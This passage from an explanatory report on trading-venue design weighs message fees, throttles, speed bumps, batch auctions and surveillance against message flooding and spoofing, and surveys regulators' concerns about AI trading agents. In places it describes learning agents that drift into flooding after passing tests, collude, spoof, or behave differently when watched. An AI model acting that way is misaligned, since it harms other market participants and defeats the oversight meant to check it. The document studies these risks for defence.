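In the race for a stale offer worth $10, a flood of messages that raised one trader's chance of winning from 50% to 80% was worth $3. Suppose the flood takes 2,000 messages and the exchange charges $0.002 for each, with no free allowance. The flood costs $4, so the trader loses $1 on average by sending it. Any charge above $0.0015 per message would make the flood unprofitable.

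The same charge is useless against a larger prize:

| Prize | Gain from the flood | Cost at $0.002 per message | Profit from flooding | Charge needed to remove the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3 | $4 | −$1 | $0.0015 |
| $100 | $30 | $4 | $26 | $0.015 |
| $1,000 | $300 | $4 | $296 | $0.15 |

An exchange can't easily fix this by basing the message fee on the largest prize, because honest traders would pay it too. The SEC's figures for Nasdaq in 2012 imply about 72 cancellations per trade in exchange-traded funds. If each cancelled order takes one message to place and one to cancel, each trade requires about 145 messages, which would cost 29 cents at $0.002 per message. A market maker that earns a cent a share on a 100-share trade would lose more than a quarter of its $1 to the fee. At $0.15 per message, the fee would be almost $22, so the market maker would have to update its prices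 less often or quote a much wider spread.

In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging firms according to their message traffic. Malinova, Park and Riordan, in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that algorithmic message traffic then fell by 30% and the gap between buying and selling prices rose by 9%.

Oslo's stock exchange got a better result later that year. It charged only firms that sent more than 70 messages per trade, and it didn't count orders that stayed in the book for over a second. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that firms sent fewer messages per trade while spreads and the number of shares on offer hardly changed. They credited the fee's design, which spared the orders most useful to investors. Eurex's allowances for market makers have the same aim.

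For a message fee to change a program's behavior, the firm must also include the fee in the program's reward. Eurex members could do this because the exchange gives them reports during the day from which they can calculate their fee. If head office pays the bill at the end of the month without adjusting the reward, the program will keep sending messages as if they were free.

### Throttles, ratios and tests in EU law

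The EU's main law on trading venues, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018 and regulates message traffic more directly. Exchanges must limit how many orders each member can send per second and be able to slow the flow when their systems are close to capacity. Their systems must also be able to handle twice the highest number of messages per second in the previous five years.

The capacity rule protects against a breakdown but does little about short queues. These form when messages arrive together, even if the engine has plenty of spare capacity over the full second.

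A throttle has a similar weakness if it counts over a full second. A member allowed 1,000 orders per second could send them all at once and occupy the engine for more than 3 milliseconds. An exchange can instead let each member earn one message every millisecond and save up at most 50. The member's average rate would be almost the same, but its largest burst would occupy the engine for only about 0.17 milliseconds.

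A message cap could hurt an honest market maker that needs to withdraw hundreds of offers at once. A rival might even trade in a way that makes the market maker use up its messages, much as a bid jammer drains an advertising budget, and then take the offers the market maker can no longer withdraw. Exempting genuine cancellations would remove most of this danger, and many exchanges already let a market maker cancel all its quotes with one message.

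MiFID II also requires exchanges to limit the ratio of orders to trades. The official ratio by number is the count of order messages divided by the number of trades, minus one. Suppose a firm makes 500 trades in a day with five messages each, for a ratio of 4. If it also sends a burst of 2,000 messages around one extra trade, its ratio rises only to about 8. The ratio for the burst alone would be 1,999, but the rest of the day's trading dilutes it. Ordinary market making in exchange-traded funds can easily produce a ratio above 8.

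Trading firms themselves must test an algorithm before using it or substantially changing it, and stress-test their systems each year at twice their highest message volume of the past six months. They must also limit how many messages they send, generate alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

These rules suit a program whose behaviour stays the same between tests. A program that keeps learning can pass a test in March and start sending bursts of messages in April without any change to its code. It isn't clear whether a gradual shift in the program's settings counts as a substantial change. Tests that replay recorded orders would also miss the problem, because the rivals in the recording can't slow down in response to the bursts. The firm's own message cap is a more reliable safeguard because it applies whatever the program has learned.

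### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to some or all messages. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which takes 350 microseconds. Delaying everyone equally doesn't change who comes first, but IEX uses the time to check prices on other exchanges and update certain orders itself. By the time a sniper's order arrives, IEX has already changed the price of the offer. The offer's owner didn't have to send a cancellation, so the sniper would have gained nothing by slowing the owner's computer or connection.

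Other exchanges delay only orders that would trade immediately and process cancellations without delay. Eurex has done this in some options since 2019, with delays of 1 or 3 milliseconds. This gives market makers that much extra time to withdraw an offer that news has made stale. An attacker would have to slow a market maker's data or connection by more than a millisecond, when 10 microseconds might have been enough before. If the market maker's software takes 10 microseconds to process each message, the attacker would have to create a backlog of 100 messages instead of one.

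Market makers can also use the head start to avoid trades they should have honoured. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds that traders could avoid by offering large enough quantities. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, 2017) found that the delay benefited market makers on Alpha and worsened trading conditions on other exchanges. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson and colleagues at the Bank of Canada, 2018) found no effect on trading costs across the whole market. In 2020 the US SEC rejected a plan for a 4-millisecond delay on Cboe's EDGA exchange because Cboe hadn't shown that it would treat traders fairly.

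Both Canadian studies measured trading costs, not floods of messages, so the benefit of speed bumps against flooding is an inference from how they work. Speed bumps have no effect on spoofing. Coscia's false orders stayed in the book for tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so a delay of one or two milliseconds wouldn't have protected the programs that reacted to them.

### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more radical change in the 2015 version of their study of the arms race. An exchange would hold an auction at fixed intervals, perhaps every tenth of a second, instead of processing orders one at a time. Everyone who trades in an auction would get the same price, and arriving a microsecond earlier within the interval would bring no advantage.

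In the example of the stale offer at $10.00 for shares now worth $10.10, the market maker usually has time to cancel before the next auction. If it doesn't, the snipers must compete on price. One bids $10.05, another $10.08, and competition takes the price close to $10.10, so most of the $10 prize goes to the market maker instead of the fastest sniper.

A flood of messages has much less effect in this system. If an auction takes place every 100 milliseconds and news arrives at a random moment, a trader delayed by 10 microseconds misses the auction only one time in 10,000. If a rival takes 10 microseconds to read each message, a burst of 2,000 would delay it by 20 milliseconds, and it would miss the auction one time in five. Even then, the attacker would get a bargain only if nobody else bid.

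Batching also makes spoofing riskier. In this design, traders can't see each other's orders until an auction is over, so a false order has to remain in place for at least one auction, where someone may trade with it, before it can mislead anyone. Spoofing is still possible, because a spoofer might place false orders at prices that are unlikely to trade.

Batching does not protect traders from being shut out if a batch can fill up. Ethereum's blocks are batches, and the winner of Fomo3D kept rivals out by filling them. Bids of zero also won many of MakerDAO's auctions while other bids were stuck. An exchange that holds batch auctions must therefore be able to accept every valid order that arrives during the interval, including in the last moments, when many traders will want to send one.

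| Tactic | Message fee or cap | Speed bump | Frequent batch auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clogging a channel | Weakened if the flood needs many messages | Weakened for attacks on protected orders | Greatly weakened if there is room for every order |
| Spoofing | Hardly affected | Not affected | Riskier for the spoofer |
| Exhausting a rival's money | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |
| Crashing a rival's program | Not affected if one message is enough | Not affected | Not affected |

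A message fee would not stop spoofing, because spoofing needs so few messages. In the Brent example, the first half of Coscia's cycle took one small order, three large ones and a few cancellations. At $0.002 each, those messages would have cost less than 2 cents in total, and the cycle made $340.

Experience with batch auctions is limited. Taiwan's stock exchange held them every five seconds during the trading day, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Cboe's European periodic auctions last at most 100 milliseconds, but they run alongside continuous markets, where the races continue. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Exchanges have less reason than investors to want races eliminated, because they earn money from fast connections and data.

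### What surveillance can see

An exchange knows which member sent each message, when the message reached each stage of the system, and what the member traded before and after. Researchers who studied quote stuffing had none of this information.

The timestamps have to be precise enough for the question being investigated, though. After the flash crash, the SEC ordered US exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared record of orders in stocks and options. Exchanges' clocks had to be within 100 microseconds of official time, but brokers' clocks only within 50 milliseconds. EU rules require fast trading firms to be within 100 microseconds. These tolerances are far larger than the 5 to 10 microseconds that typically decided a race in London, so records from two firms can show that both reacted to the same news but not who reacted first. An exchange can determine who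 was first with its own network clocks, such as Deutsche Börse's, which agree to about a nanosecond.

An exchange can also calculate how much one firm delayed the others. It would replay the day's messages through a copy of its system, first with the firm's burst and then without it. Suppose the system processes 300 messages per millisecond, and a rival's cancellation arrives just behind a burst of 300. The cancellation waits a millisecond in the first replay and not at all in the second, so the burst caused the whole delay.

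The timing of these delays is more informative than their total, which would mostly identify the busiest market makers. A firm's bursts are probably a by-product of quoting if they delay others evenly throughout the day, but if nearly all the delay falls on rivals in races that the firm then wins, the exchange has good reason to ask for an explanation. If the firm uses a learning program, the exchange could also ask when the program's settings changed and check whether the bursts began at the same time.

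The replay covers only the exchange's own queues, so investigators need a rival's records to measure how far its software fell behind while reading the public feed. Timestamps also don't show why a program sent a burst, so investigators need the sending firm's internal records to determine the reason.

### What regulators have said and built

Regulators have so far worried more about AI agents that move prices together than about agents that slow each other down. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the British financial system. In a May 2024 speech, he warned that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock" and told firms to avoid strategies that profit from instability (Reuters, 2024).

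Hall also wanted firms to train and test trading agents in sandboxes with many other agents, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*. This would be much better than replaying old orders, because the other agents could react. But the sandbox would also need queues that can fill up in order to reveal whether an agent has learned to flood the market with messages.

In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets yet (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He sounded more worried a year later in "Principals and Agents", a speech he gave at a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026 (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Hall's view was that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could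 amplify market stress*). His committee's assessment that month raised similar concerns about agents that respond to the same information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

These are mostly problems of prices and herding, although a herd of agents can also clog a channel.

The Bank of England has started to test for herding. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden denied that it was taking a "wait and see" approach (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes the Bank's scenario analysis and simulations, and its work with other countries on how agents might affect trading.

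Breeden went further in *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech to central bankers, saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). The Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞, in *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), reports that the Bank is studying herding with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. One question is whether regulators need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market if AI models malfunction.

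A switch that halts trading across the whole market might contain a crash, but it would be far too crude for a flood of messages that decides one race. It would stop the victims as well as the attacker from trading, and it would give anyone who would gain from a halt a reason to provoke one. If the exchange can identify the program responsible, disconnecting only that program is more proportionate.

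Breeden also compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. If a trading agent behaves this way, passing a test is weaker evidence of how it will trade afterwards, and exchanges should give more weight to records of its live behaviour.

Michael Selig, chairman of the US CFTC, has said the agency is building its own AI to police markets (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). He has also promised a "grounded" approach to finance run by agents and asked the industry for advice (Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). At a forum on 28 October 2026, he asked who is accountable when software trades cryptocurrency for its user, giving the example of a refrigerator that invests in ether (EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading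 Agents* (2026)).

Other agencies are using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications, as Davis reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (2026). Reading communications could help prove what people at a firm knew, but it wouldn't uncover a tactic that a program had learned and nobody had discussed. A tool trained on past enforcement cases would have many examples of spoofing to learn from but hardly any proven cases of deliberate flooding.

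The most detailed proposal is *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025), whose third author also ran the experiment with trading programs and social media posts. They argue that existing rules assume a fixed model that a firm can check once, and propose four layers of supervision:

1. Modules beside each model that enforce limits on its behaviour within milliseconds.
2. Firm-wide controls that combine data from all the firm's models and apply the relevant laws and policies.
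3. Agents run by regulators that look for collusion or instability in anonymised data from many firms.
4. Checks by independent auditors.

The supervisors could give a model less freedom in risky conditions and more in safe ones. Kurshan and colleagues also want the layers to be independent, so that an attacker who took over one couldn't disable the rest. In their example of the framework, spoofing emerges among several trading agents, and the controls quarantine it as it happens.

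This design is well suited to stopping spoofing. One of Coscia's cycles took 609 milliseconds, which gives a module that reacts in a few milliseconds time to notice the false orders and block the next ones. A race for a stale price ends long before the module could react, so the module would have to enforce a message cap set in advance. The regulators' agents might detect collusion from anonymised records of positions and trades, but to find a flood of messages they would need the exchange's measurements of who delayed whom.
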